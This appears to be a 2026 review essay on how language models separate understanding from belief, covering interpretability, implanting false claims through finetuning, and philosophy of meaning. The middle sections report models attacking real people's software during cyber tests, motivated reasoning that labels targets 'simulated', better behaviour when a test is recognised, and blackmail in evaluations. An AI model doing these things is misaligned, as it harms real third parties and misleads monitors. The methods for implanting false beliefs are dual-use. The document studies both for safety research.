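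The combined direction was much less useful in DeepSeek 7B. Accuracy on mistaken characters rose from 47 to 74 per cent, but accuracy on informed characters fell from 73 to 63 per cent, and the share of stories the model got right in both versions rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. Steering seems mostly to have made DeepSeek more likely to attribute false beliefs, whether or not the character had one. In Mistral, the improvement on both versions suggests that steering helped the model use what it had encoded about who saw what.

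The combined direction taken from belief questions also helped Mistral predict what a character would do next. Applying it raised accuracy on mistaken characters from 30 to 40 per cent. A direction that affected only the wording of answers about belief would probably not have improved these predictions.

### How a model looks up what a character believes

Steering can change an answer without revealing how the model reached it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in simple stories, mainly using Llama 3 70B. Here is a story of the kind they used:

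*Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer. Then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does. What does Carla believe the cup contains?*

The model answers "coffee". According to Prakash and colleagues, it does so in four steps:

1. As it reads, the model marks each character, container and drink by its order in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
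2. At the word "coffee", the model stores the marks of the character and container that go with it, "second character" and "second container", along with coffee's own mark, "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies "second character" and "second container" to the final token, where it will produce its answer. Its attention heads match these marks with the ones stored at "coffee" and bring back "second drink".
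4. The model then finds the drink marked "second drink" and brings back the word itself.

The researchers call each of these matches a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, with one half on the coat and the other in the owner's pocket. They suggest that models learn this method because the story comes before the question, so it helps to store information in a form that is easy to find later.

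To test this account, the researchers copied activations between runs on different stories. Suppose that in another story Carla fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. The answer to the same question is now "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they copied the final token's activations from this run into the original one after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories they tested.

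Copying the same token at layers between 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The four steps explain this result. At those layers the final token holds the mark "first drink" but not yet the word "tea", and the first drink in the original story is beer. If the model had already fetched the word, copying the token there would also have produced "tea".

Another swap tested the marks stored with each drink. The researchers gave the model the original story with its two sentences in reverse order, so coffee came first and beer second. They then copied the activations at "coffee" and "beer" onto the same words in the original run. Between layers 33 and 38, this switched the answer from "coffee" to "beer", even though the words stayed the same and only their marks changed.

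They also changed the marks on the characters and containers themselves, at layers 20 to 34. This switched the answer only if they held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the new marks spread to both the drinks and the question, and the two copies still matched, so the answer stayed the same, just as changing the number on both halves of a cloakroom ticket would still get the owner the right coat.

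If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, he should know that the cup contains coffee. To see how the model handles this, the researchers copied activations from a story in which one character can see the other into one in which he can't. Copying the activations for the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink at layers 10 to 23. Copying those for the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither was enough by itself, but copying both together worked. This suggests that another lookback there matches the sentence about visibility with the question. It probably retrieves the mark of the character being watched, but stories with only two characters can't settle this.

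These experiments are unusually good evidence that a model uses the information researchers found, because the account predicted which wrong answers interventions at specific layers would produce. Prakash and colleagues found similar results in two other models and reported that the mechanism generalised to the collection of stories that includes Noor's. But they tested only stories that the models answered correctly. In their own simple stories, a character either knows what a container holds or has no idea, so those stories do not show how a model represents a false belief.

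The lookback mechanism also has no step that checks whether the characters are real. It would work just as well if they were Holmes and Watson, or if Bob and Carla were real people in a news report. It could help a model track what is true in a story and report what the characters believe, but the model would need something else to mark the story as fiction.

### Acting on what is real

Whether people are real matters much more when a model can affect them. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.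 In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by someone unconnected to the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), this caused no real-world harm.

During this attempt, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated, which could explain its behavior, since attacking a simulated person harms nobody. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulator with no internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the software's maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then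 either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. With an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. The researchers put this instruction in the summary, and it might have worked better in the user's own message.

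Six of the seven models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Being committed to a claim includes acting on it, so Mythos 5's correct answers do not show that it was committed to the maintainer being real while it worked. Its attacks do not show the opposite either, because a model that cared more about finishing its task than about harming people could attack someone it took to be real. Asking about the maintainer might also have changed the role the model was playing, a possibility Lampinen and colleagues raised about their own questions.

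The models' written reasoning gives some evidence about which of these explanations is right. Possible harm to real people came up in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that led to an attack, depending on the model, so in many runs the question of who might get hurt apparently never arose. This resembles the model that has the information that Holmes never existed but includes him in a list of Baker Street residents because nobody asked whether he was real.

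Mythos 5 often addressed the question but got it wrong. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use them too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in models' answers about the maintainer. Mythos 5 used them most, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also answered that the maintainer was simulated more often as the task went on, although the evidence for this had not improved.

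The researchers interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion makes its current plan acceptable. If they are right, the claim that "the maintainer is simulated" did more to justify the attack than to cause it. That would explain why evidence against the claim changed the model's answers but not its actions. Such reasoning can also mislead automated monitors of model behavior, because they may accept the model's claim that nobody real is involved.

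The replay changed only the text the model read. Changing its activations would be a more direct test. Researchers could look for a direction that separates runs with real targets from runs with simulated ones, then steer towards "real" while the model works. If the attacks continued, disbelief that the maintainer was real would be a poor explanation for them. The direction would have to come from long tasks like this one, because the effect of steering reversed after the chakras conversation.

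### Recognising a staged situation

A model can also mistake a real situation for a staged one because people have misinformed it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. These models started from a false premise, whereas Mythos 5 in the replay had a summary full of evidence that its target was real.

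A model that thinks its target is simulated may do things it would not do to a real person, so a test of its conduct can exaggerate the danger. Tests can also understate the danger, because a model may act better when it thinks someone is checking its behavior.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both in a larger evaluation of eight models. They gave each model 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. They also searched the models' written reasoning for statements that the results from their software tools were fabricated, as they were.

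| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Mythos 5 attacked most often but seldom stated that its tool results were fabricated, so a suspicion of fabrication cannot explain most of its attacks. GPT-6 Astra is harder to assess because it usually recognised the fabrication and might have acted differently towards a real target. Its attacks violated its instructions whether or not the target was real.

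Models could also suspect that an online service was simulated without doubting their tools. Most considered this possibility in more than half of their runs. All except GPT-6 Astra said more often that services were real than that they were simulated, and the same run often contained both statements. A model's answer to whether its surroundings are real can therefore change within a task, much as Gemma's probe readings changed when it took different sides in an argument.

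Awareness of being tested makes the improvement in newer Claude models hard to interpret. While working, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the challenge was a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the challenge was for, it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time. Later Claude models attacked far less often and recognised the test far more often. They may have become better behaved, or only better at recognising tests. Their written reasoning is not enough to tell which, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

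## Training models on false and fictional documents

Most of the experiments so far put a story, premise or persona in the prompt, where the model can still read the words that introduce it when it answers. Training instead changes the model's internal settings, called weights, and the model must later answer without the training text in front of it. A person in that position may remember a fact but forget that it came from a novel. If models can also separate understanding from belief after training, they should be able to learn what a false document says without treating it as true.

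### Implanting a false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false claims in language models. One was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and implanted one claim at a time. Their main method was synthetic document finetuning:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake's world, bakers also use frozen butter and add boiling water to the batter.
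2. Another model listed types of document that could mention this, such as textbooks and news articles, and produced ideas for each type. It then wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and revised them.
3. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They trained the chat model to predict all this text, as in its first training, but did not train it to predict the tag.

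The tag and the web pages were meant to limit a side effect, in which the trained model brought up the implanted subject in answers that had little to do with it. With them, the model did this much less often, but it still gave the false answer when someone asked about the subject.

The variety of the documents also mattered. Training on paraphrases of the description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for tasks that depended on the claim indirectly.

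Slocum and colleagues graded the claims by how strongly a model's existing knowledge contradicts them. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its original training text ends.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
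| Subtle | Children dream only in black and white until they are three or four | Background knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection |
| Egregious | Cakes bake at 450°F | Basic knowledge that contradicts it |

They compared document training with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 prompts designed to make the claim convincing, and used the best one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which alters the weights in one layer to replace a single association, such as changing 350°F to 450°F. Because AlphaEdit handles only short statements, they split each description into many single-sentence edits.

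### How the claims held up

The researchers first tested whether models used a claim when the task did not mention it, which is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. For the cake claim, they asked for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Prompted models and document-trained models both used most of the claims, but they used the egregious ones less in practical tasks such as writing code. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a claim but not the others.

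Prompting and document training had different effects when the researchers challenged the models on false claims. They told models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense. They also asked models to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim. One model's prompt stated that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022. When told to rely on what it actually believed, the model correctly answered that the voters had rejected the change. A model trained on documents about the same false result continued to assert it.

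Another test is especially useful for distinguishing belief from pretence. Slocum and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the false answer would cause real harm, and compared document-trained models with a model that had not been trained on the documents but was told to pretend. The pretending model abandoned subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff much more often than the document-trained models did. If the document-trained models had only been pretending, they should have abandoned these claims about as often.

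More reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, was instructed to look for contradictions and wrote up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before it answered. It changed its position during that reasoning in at most about 10 per cent of cases. In one answer about cakes, it acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question the beliefs they already hold, so a model trained to question them might behave differently.

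Beliefs in egregious claims were less robust. A model trained to think that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When researchers showed models the true and false descriptions side by side, the models usually chose the true one if the false claim was egregious. Smith and colleagues argue that this dependence on context probably comes mostly from what a belief is about, not from how the model acquired it. They also point out that researchers test implanted beliefs in much the same way as any other belief. Document training therefore can't provide a case where a model is already known to believe something, which researchers would need to check the tests.

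### Probing for implanted falsehoods

Slocum and colleagues next trained an ordinary truth probe on statements about real things, such as companies, artists and plants. They applied it to both answers to a question, such as 350°F and 450°F, and counted a claim as implanted only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Document training usually reversed the probe's classifications in this way, except for the most egregious claims.

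Prompting also reversed the readings, which fits the earlier evidence that they shift when the text asserts the claim under test. Instructions to scrutinise the claim then lowered the readings more in prompted models than in document-trained ones.

An ordinary probe could miss a subtler sign that a claim is an implanted falsehood. To look for one, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they had not trained the model on. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. Because some of the implanted claims were true, the probe could not succeed merely by detecting which subjects had come from synthetic documents.

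This stricter probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. The post-cutoff misses are less surprising, because the model had never learned what really happened. The other three are better evidence that training can replace knowledge, because the original training text contradicted those claims.

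A probe may succeed by detecting some difference between statements other than whether the model believes them. To find out what the probe had detected, Slocum and colleagues compared its direction with those of features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. Some of the closest matches were features for false statements about geography and for conspiracy theories. Another was a feature for hypothetical scenarios, such as hitting a baseball pitched at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and it pointed in the direction that the probe classifies as false.

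This raises the possibility that a model stores an implanted falsehood somewhat like a supposition, as something true within a frame. The evidence is thin. The feature for hypotheticals ranked only 14th among the matches, and it responds mainly to scenarios that defy physics. Several egregious claims also defy physics, including one about honeybees that break the sound barrier, so the feature may reflect their subject matter rather than their status. The probe also matched features for things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe was probably partly detecting their style.

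### Documents marked as false

In a further set of experiments, some of the training documents carried a label marking them as false. The simplest label described each one as a synthetic document "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer label also summarised the false description and identified its errors. When asked whether a labelled document was trustworthy, a model easily found the label and answered that the document was false. Yet training on labelled documents implanted the more plausible claims about as well as training on unlabelled ones, and the labels weakened belief only in the egregious claims.

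An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the assistant stated the false claim. Before each conversation, they added a prompt that gave the false description, labeled it as false and instructed the model that it "must pretend as if these facts are true". When they tested the model without this prompt, it no longer gave the false answers. The table compares the main versions.

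| What the training text included | Format | Effect on the implanted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Label saying the text is false | Documents | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Label that also lists the false parts | Documents | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Label saying the text is false | Conversations | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Summary and instruction to pretend | Documents | Egregious claims blocked, others weaker on the hardest test |
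| Summary and instruction to pretend | Conversations | All claims blocked |

A more conspicuous label made no difference to plausible claims, even when it called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan". This counts against the explanation that models overlook the labels during training. Two other results also count against it. The original Llama model rated most of the unlabelled documents as highly artificial and still learned from them, and training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic document finetuning did not prevent such learning. However, a model that can identify a fake when asked may not use that ability while learning to predict the text.

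The aim of the training suggests another explanation. For each word, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log P(next word | all the words before it)

In a cake document, the words after "preheat the oven to" are "450°F" whether or not a label at the top calls the document false. Suppose a model gives "450" a probability of 0.02. A training step then raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − 0.02, or 0.98. None of the cake documents recommends 350°F, so none pushes the other way. But if a prompt has stated the claim and told the model to pretend, the model might already give "450" a probability of 0.9. The push is then proportional to only 0.1, so the model has little left to learn. These probabilities are invented, but Llama, before any such training, did already give the false answers to simple questions when told to pretend.

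This cannot be the whole explanation, because the longer label also summarised the false claim. That should have made "450" easier to predict, yet models still adopted plausible claims. The instruction to pretend evidently has an effect beyond that of the information alone.

Slocum and colleagues propose that the instruction to pretend gives the model a role, so that training changes what it says in that role and leaves its ordinary answers alone. This would explain why pretending worked best in conversations, where the assistant is a speaker who can play a part. The conversational format alone does not explain the result, because labels without an instruction to pretend did little in conversations. The proposal also fits the persona experiments of Sturgeon and colleagues, in which training on in-character answers barely changed how Llama encoded the character's false beliefs. Anthropic reports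 a similar result for behavior, in which instructing a model to misbehave during training, a technique called inoculation prompting, improves its behavior afterwards.

The role explanation fits the results best, although Slocum and colleagues did not look in the activations for a separate role. The model may instead have learned simply to give false answers whenever the instruction was present. However, every document in the standard method began with the same tag, and models trained that way gave false answers without it, so a constant opening is not enough to confine what a model learns. In Nichols and Stich's terms, telling the model to pretend was enough to quarantine a premise, which calling the premise false usually failed to do.

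### Whether models learn more from reliable sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn to give less weight to a source that has often been wrong. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings. Some training texts defined a string, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" stands for Cleopatra and "qwerty" is a tag that acts as the source. Other texts asked questions about the string, such as what xyz did, and gave answers, such as "Queen". The answers always fitted the person named in the definition if it had one tag, and never did if it had the other.

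The researchers then trained the model on new definitions, each marked with one of the two tags, but without any questions. The model later answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger in bigger models. Since the tags were random strings, the model could only have learned their reliability from the first round of training.

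The unreliable tag did not block learning completely. In the first round, definitions with this tag made the model's answers slightly worse than no definitions at all, so the model had absorbed some of them despite the evidence against them. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly whose name a string replaced, definitions with a tag the model had never seen led to better answers than definitions with the reliable tag. They could not explain this result.

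Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect by rewriting their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, but this made little difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some claims, but it also made the documents more generic. Stating the claim clearly and consistently across documents mattered more.

These results are compatible. In the experiment with random strings, the tag was the only clue to which definitions were useful, while the cake documents repeated one claim thousands of times without contradiction. Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility within a prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from different sources. The models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the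 less credible source's information could reverse this preference.

### Damage to unrelated knowledge of fiction

Training on false documents can also change a model's judgements about things that the documents never mention. Nutter and colleagues trained chat models on synthetic documents about AI systems with particular habits, such as promoting themselves. The documents treated invented companies and products as real. After this training, the probability that Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 to 55 per cent on average, and the probability it gave to the Tyrell Corporation being real rose from 3 to 53 per cent. Nutter and colleagues call this reality drift.

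The table shows by how many percentage points training narrowed the gap between the models' scores for real and unreal things. The last column is for grafting, in which the researchers trained the base model on the documents, then added the resulting change in its weights to the chat model.

| Comparison | Before training | After training the chat model | After grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: real and well-known fictional | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
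| Qwen: real and made-up | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama: real and well-known fictional | 86.5 | 50.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama: real and made-up | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |

Grafting implanted the invented companies at least as firmly as training the chat model on the documents did, so a model can come to treat new entities as real without losing as much of its ability to tell which others are real. Nutter and colleagues also trained a base model on the documents and then turned it into a chat model. This model treated the invented companies as real too, but its scores for unrelated made-up things ended only 5 points above those of a comparison model. They suspect that training a chat model on documents disrupts what it gained from chat training, and these results support that.

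A tag like the one Slocum and colleagues used also removed much of the drift. In Qwen, the tag cut the average probability of being real from 51.7 to 25.7 per cent for well-known fiction and from 58.8 to 27.7 per cent for made-up things.

The probes suggest that the models did not quite come to believe that Harry Potter exists. In Qwen, the average probe reading for statements that made-up things exist rose only from 45 to 50 per cent, while the reading for real things fell from 76 to 60 per cent. The gap between real and made-up things therefore narrowed, mostly because the reading for real things fell. Some of the rise in Qwen's answers could come from the model becoming more likely to complete the sentence with "real". A model that acted as if Harry Potter existed, for instance by searching public records for his birth certificate, would be stronger evidence of commitment.

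### Learning from novels and stories

These documents presented false claims as fact, sometimes under a warning. Much of the fiction in ordinary training data, however, comes from novels. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, studied what novels contribute by training two versions of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. One version learned from 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels.

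On unseen Wikipedia articles, the version trained without novels guessed 65 per cent of missing words correctly, and the version trained with them 63 per cent. Training with novels still improved guesses for "you", "she", "know", "want" and other words common in dialogue or descriptions of people. The version trained with novels did worse on some proper names, such as "Michelle", but it had also seen less of Wikipedia. On unseen novels, accuracy was 54 per cent without novels in training and 66 per cent with them. Sentences generated by the Wikipedia version included details like election dates and chart positions, while about half of those from the other version contained dialogue.

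BERT therefore learned from novels how people talk and what they notice about one another, and much of this also holds outside fiction. The experiment did not test whether BERT also treated the events in the novels as real.

Fiction can also change a model's behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on clearly fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail. Together with documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, the stories reduced a model's blackmail rate in a test from 65 to 19 per cent. Stories alone also reduced misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues think that an AI model may treat such a test as the opening of a drama and behave as AI characters usually do in fiction. If so, the stories changed the model's expectations about the character it was playing. The model could have learned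 this while still representing every story as fictional.

People also take some information from fiction into their knowledge of the world. *The Representation of Fictional Information* (1991) reported experiments in which people read short stories containing invented facts. In one experiment, these facts affected readers' judgements about the real world. In another, readers' memories of the facts still showed signs of being kept separate from real-world knowledge. The researchers concluded that readers form hybrid representations, partly merged with what they know about the real world and partly separate from it.

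Document-trained models show a similar mixture. An implanted claim can guide a model's answers and register as true on an ordinary probe, while a stricter probe still distinguishes it from real knowledge. The comparison is loose, because the models trained on thousands of documents asserting one claim, while the readers found their facts in short stories. Learning facts from fiction is also not always a mistake. Someone who reads the Holmes stories can learn a good deal about Victorian London, most of it true, but the stories seldom indicate which details Doyle invented.

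## Whether understanding what people mean requires sharing their commitments

A historian who explains Stokes's theory of the aether rejects its main claim but agrees with Stokes about much else, including what light, fluids and the earth are. Whether understanding requires shared commitments may therefore depend on which commitments are meant. Understanding someone could require sharing most of their beliefs, a particular belief that goes with one of their words, or their values. Philosophers have defended all three requirements, on different grounds.

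### Why interpretation needs broad agreement

The American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language. The interpreter can observe when speakers accept a sentence, but their acceptance depends on both what the sentence means and what they believe. If people say "blick" whenever it rains, "blick" probably means that it is raining. But this assumes that they can tell when it is raining. If they were usually wrong about the weather, "blick" could mean almost anything. Davidson concluded that an interpreter has to assume that speakers are mostly right. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity.

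The same problem arises between people who speak the same language. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are both two-masted boats that differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have misjudged where that mast stands, or may use "yawl" for what other people call ketches. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, a difference in vocabulary is the better explanation. The listener can reach this explanation only by assuming that the friend is right about other things, such as where the mast is.

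Davidson also asked whether people who thought the earth was flat had beliefs about the earth. We take the earth to be a large, solid body that circles a star. The less of this someone believes, the less clear it is that they are thinking about the earth. He argued that a person can be wrong about something only if they are right about enough else to have it in mind. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, Davidson held that nobody could be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically different from their own. An interpreter who could translate those people's language would find widespread agreement, and one who could not would have little reason to think it was a language.

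This is a strong argument that understanding people requires sharing many of their beliefs, but not that it requires sharing any particular belief. Modern chemists agree with the phlogiston chemists that wood burns, that a candle goes out in a sealed jar and that some metals turn to powder when heated. This agreement is enough for them to work out what phlogiston was supposed to explain, even though they deny that it exists.

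### Words that seem to carry a belief

Some philosophers hold that understanding a word means being disposed to make certain inferences with it. For example, someone who accepts "It is cold and wet" but sees no reason to accept "It is cold" does not seem to understand "and". This view implies that understanding some other words requires holding particular beliefs about the world.

The British philosopher Michael Dummett's test case was "Boche", an old insult for Germans. When Boghossian and Williamson debated the example in *Blind Reasoning* in 2003, Paul Boghossian stated its use as two rules:

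If x is German, then x is Boche.

If x is Boche, then x is cruel.

Together, the rules imply that anyone who is German is cruel. People who reject that conclusion cannot avoid it by denying that there are any Boche, because under the rules this would mean there are no Germans. Brandom, who shares the inferential view, concluded that people who reject the inference can only refuse to use the word. But if having the concept requires accepting both rules, then only people who think Germans are cruel have it, and those who object to the insult do not understand it.

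Timothy Williamson replied that he and Boghossian were both counterexamples. Neither accepts the rules for "Boche", but they find the word offensive because they know what xenophobes mean by it. *Inference, Reference and the Semantics of Pejoratives* (Williamson, 2003) separates what makes a sentence true from its tone. On this account, "Klaus is a Boche" is true if Klaus is German, and the contempt belongs to the tone. Ramírez (2012) points out in *'Boghossian's Blind Reasoning', Conditionalization, and Thick Concepts* that people who find the remark repugnant would then, awkwardly, have to accept it as true.

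McCullagh (2011), in *How to Use a Concept You Reject*, offers a way to keep the inferential view without implying that only xenophobes understand the word "Boche". He separates direct uses of a concept, as in "Klaus is a Boche", from uses that specify what somebody thinks, as in "John thinks that Klaus is a Boche". The inferential rules govern only direct uses, so a person who rejects them can still give the de dicto report. McCullagh suggests that the reporter might have to accept inferences about John, such as from "John believes that Klaus is a Boche" to "John believes that Klaus is cruel". These inferences concern John's commitments and imply nothing about what Klaus is like.

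McCullagh's proposal assumes that someone who can use a concept in a report has that concept, at least to some degree. Recanati rejects a related assumption of Williamson's, that understanding a word is enough for having the concept it expresses. If Recanati is right, people who reject the insult "Boche" might understand it without having the concept it expresses. They would still understand xenophobes without sharing their view of Germans.

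### Experts who reject defining inferences

Insults are an unusual kind of word, so Williamson also looked for counterexamples among the simplest logical truths. The University of Notre Dame's course notes *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011) describe two people he invented who refuse to accept "Every vixen is a vixen". Peter thinks that a sentence beginning "Every vixen" implies that there is at least one vixen, and a conspiracy theory has convinced him that there are no foxes. Stephen thinks that vague words such as "vixen" leave some sentences neither true nor false, and that this is one of them. Both speak excellent English despite their odd opinions, and could even be philosophers who have published articles on the word "every".

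Williamson also had a real example, the logician Vann McGee. Most people regard the rule called modus ponens as basic to the word "if": from "If A, then B" and "A", infer "B". McGee presented a counterexample based on the American presidential election of 1980. Opinion polls showed Ronald Reagan, a Republican, well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson, another Republican, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to accept two claims:

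If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.

A Republican will win.

Modus ponens leads from these premises to "If Reagan does not win, Anderson will." But the polls gave no reason to believe that, because Carter was in second place. Most philosophers think that modus ponens is valid and that something is wrong with McGee's counterexample, but it would be absurd to conclude that he does not understand "if".

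Boghossian responded by weakening the requirement. On his later view, someone who understands "if" must be disposed to accept modus ponens, but theoretical doubts can override the disposition. Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, argues that even this disposition is unnecessary. He holds that grasping a concept means knowing what counts as using it properly, and a person can know this without being inclined to use it that way, just as someone can know the rules of a game they refuse to play. Wright adds that speakers should follow the rules by default, so they need a reason to depart from them, such as McGee's logical argument or a moral objection to "Boche". He leaves open whether logical words need a closer link between understanding and use than other words do.

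Wikforss, in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, agrees with Williamson that no single belief is necessary for understanding, but holds that understanding still has some necessary connection to belief. She points out that his examples are convincing because each comes with a story that explains the strange opinion. Without the conspiracy theory and the view about "every", Peter would be refusing to accept "Every vixen is a vixen" for no reason, and we would doubt that he understood it. Wikforss also discusses a speaker who says that he drinks orangutans for breakfast. He might work at a zoo, or a quack might have sold him something labelled orangutan juice. Without such a story, he probably means orange juice.

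Williamson replies that such stories only make it easier for us to understand a speaker, and that the speaker can understand the word without them. This is plausible for one or two odd opinions, but much less plausible for someone who has a strange opinion about every sentence containing "orangutan", because it becomes hard to say why that person still means orangutan by the word. Williamson appeals to the speaker's connections with the rest of the community, but Wikforss objects that people belong to the same linguistic community only if they mean the same things by their words. Her view requires a reasonable body of beliefs but no particular belief, which is close to what Davidson's argument supports.

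### Separating the aether from belief in it

People who understand "aether" must still accept something that distinguishes it from "phlogiston". Boghossian gives a precise account of what this might be, using a method that Russell, Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis developed for the terms of scientific theories. Boghossian's own example is the neutrino, a subatomic particle, but the method also works for the aether. Let T(x) be a short version of the physicists' description:

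T(x): x fills all of space, and light is a wave in x

The theory's claim is T(aether). We can split it into two parts:

S: ∃x T(x)

M: ∃x T(x) → T(aether)

S is the claim that something fits the description, and M is the claim that if anything fits it, the aether does. Together they imply T(aether). T(aether) in turn implies S, because whatever is true of the aether is true of something, and M, because a conditional of this kind is true whenever its second half is. The theory can therefore be split into S and M without losing any content. On Boghossian's account, having the concept requires accepting M but not S.

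| Person | S: something fits the description | M: if anything does, the aether does |
|---|---|---|
| A physicist in 1850 who believes in the aether | Accepts | Accepts |
| A modern historian of physics | Rejects | Accepts |
| A student who confuses the aether with the anaesthetic ether | Rejects | Does not accept |

Boghossian allows that someone could invent a concept that people can have only if they believe that the thing it describes exists. Anyone who said "There is no such thing" would then lack the concept they were trying to reject. He considers such concepts real but defective, because people should be able to ask whether a thing exists and to disagree about the answer. His example is a theorist who decides that water consists of a further substance, "aqua", which itself consists of H₂O. If nobody could have the concept of aqua without believing in aqua, the theorist would have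 made a doubtful theory impossible to question.

As the formula stands, accepting M is too easy for people who reject S. In standard logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. If nothing carries light waves, then "If anything carries light waves, phlogiston does" is also true. The historian and the confused student both reject S, so both would have to accept it. To avoid this, we can interpret M as a conclusion that people draw from a supposition. The historian supposes that something fills space and carries light, and concludes that the aether does, not phlogiston. Boghossian describes the requirement in roughly this way, as what someone would be willing to believe on the assumption that the theory is true. Having the concept then depends on an ability to reason from a premise without believing it, like the ability Nichols and Stich describe in pretence.

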